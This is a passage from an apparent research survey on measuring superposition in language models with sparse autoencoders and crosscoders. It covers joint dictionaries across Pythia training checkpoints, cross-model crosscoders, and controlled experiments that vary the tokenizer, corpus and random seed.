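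A joint dictionary keeps the width, training run and latent indices the same for every checkpoint, but its latents depend on which checkpoints are included. In a dictionary for Pythia-1B that covered the whole of training, 24.1% of the latents were strong early and then faded. In a new dictionary fitted without the checkpoints before step 256, 0.02% showed this pattern. Leaving the early steps out of the measurement does not by itself explain the drop, because 25.4% of the original dictionary's latents still showed the pattern when measured only from step 256 onward. Adding a third model to a joint dictionary for two models could similarly change what it shows about the first two.

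Raising the sparsity penalty from 0.3 to 1.8 in the Pythia-160M dictionary also increased the share of latents that persisted throughout training from under 1% to 83%. The timing of the main change in the output matrix varied much less, and it fell between steps 512 and about 1,600 in 20 of 21 dictionaries. This suggests that joint dictionaries are more reliable for dating a change than for counting the latents involved in it.

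Jiralerspong and Bricken extended crosscoders to models with different tokenizers and architectures. They trained the crosscoders on 100 million aligned pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chats. One crosscoder compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B. Another compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, even though their layers differ in size (2,880 and 4,096 dimensions). Each model has its own encoder. A standard crosscoder averages the two encoders' outputs, keeps the largest values, and reconstructs both activation vectors from the same latents.

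An ordinary count cannot compare superposition in this design, because both models share the same latent values and therefore have the same L0 and F. To get a separate F for each model, a researcher could multiply each latent's activation by the length of its direction in that model. Suppose two latents are equally active, and their directions both have length 1 in the first model but lengths 1 and 0.1 in the second. F is then 2 for the first model and 1.36 for the second. Nobody appears to have tested whether this weighted version measures superposition.

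A crosscoder can also hide features that only one model has. Training favors shared features, because a latent that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the loss more than a latent that helps with only one. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's synthetic tests, crosscoders learned the shared features first. In their comparison of Llama and Qwen, even for the 500 latents most specific to Llama, the Qwen direction made up an average of 11% of the combined length of the latent's two directions.

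Researchers comparing GPT-OSS and DeepSeek reserved part of the dictionary for each model, setting aside 6,554 latents for each and sharing the other 117,964. On synthetic data, this method recovered more of the features that belonged to only one model, but it generally also wrongly labelled more features as exclusive. The reserved latents can help researchers find differences, such as a latent in Qwen related to Chinese government positions. But they can't show which model has more features of its own, because the researchers reserved the same number for both.

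### Testing one difference at a time

Showing that a tokenizer or corpus caused a gap requires models that differ in one factor, although changing one often changes something else too:

| Factor under test | What the models can share | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Architecture, initial values, documents and their order | Number of training tokens; size of the input and output matrices |
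| Corpus | Architecture, initial values, tokenizer, number of training tokens | Bytes of text; how well the tokenizer suits each corpus |
| Width | Depth, tokenizer, documents and their order | Dictionary width or expansion factor; suitable learning rate |

The TokEval and TokSuite collections nearly match the first row. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) varied the tokenizers' training text, the rules for splitting text before the vocabulary is built, and the algorithm that builds it. Schaeffer and Koyejo count 85 tokenizers in the set. Pairs of models with equal vocabulary sizes would be the best choice because their parameter counts would also be equal.

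*TokSuite* trained each model on 100 billion tokens, which was about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level tokenizer but 471 gigabytes for Gemma 2's. As a check, it also trained four models on equal amounts of text. An SAE study could run the same check to see whether any gap between its models remains.

The Pythia series has nearly matched pairs of models for studying the effect of the corpus. EleutherAI trained each model size once on the Pile and once on a deduplicated version, with the same architecture and tokenizer. But the two corpora are very similar, so comparing them shows little about how a model trained on code differs from one trained on news. Models that share only a tokenizer are less suitable. For example, OPT uses GPT-2's tokenizer, but the two differ in training recipe as well as corpus.

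Once the models are matched, a researcher can apply the frontier procedure to the same layer of each, using the same dictionary widths and training passages. For the main count, it is better to train a separate SAE on each model, because a crosscoder makes each model's count depend on the other model.

The experiment also needs models that differ only in their random seed, like the second Pythia model in the comparison with Mamba. Otherwise a difference between two tokenizers could just be variation between training runs. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that benchmark scores in TokEval varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between runs. If F/m varies similarly, the experiment will need more than one model per tokenizer.

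*Learning to Read Out* used much of this design to study a different factor, the learning rate of the output matrix. It trained three models of 31 million parameters that differed only in this rate. All three started from the same initial values and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. The dictionary width and sparsity penalty were also the same for all three. A higher learning rate made the output matrix develop earlier but had little effect on the final loss.

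That study measured the timing of learning, not superposition, and it trained each model only once. Varying the tokenizer or corpus instead of the learning rate, and measuring superposition, would make it a direct test. Each model took about 21 hours on a single GPU, so training three seeds for each combination of two tokenizers and two corpora would take about 250 GPU-hours before any SAE training. Varying both factors together would also show whether the effect of a tokenizer depends on the corpus.
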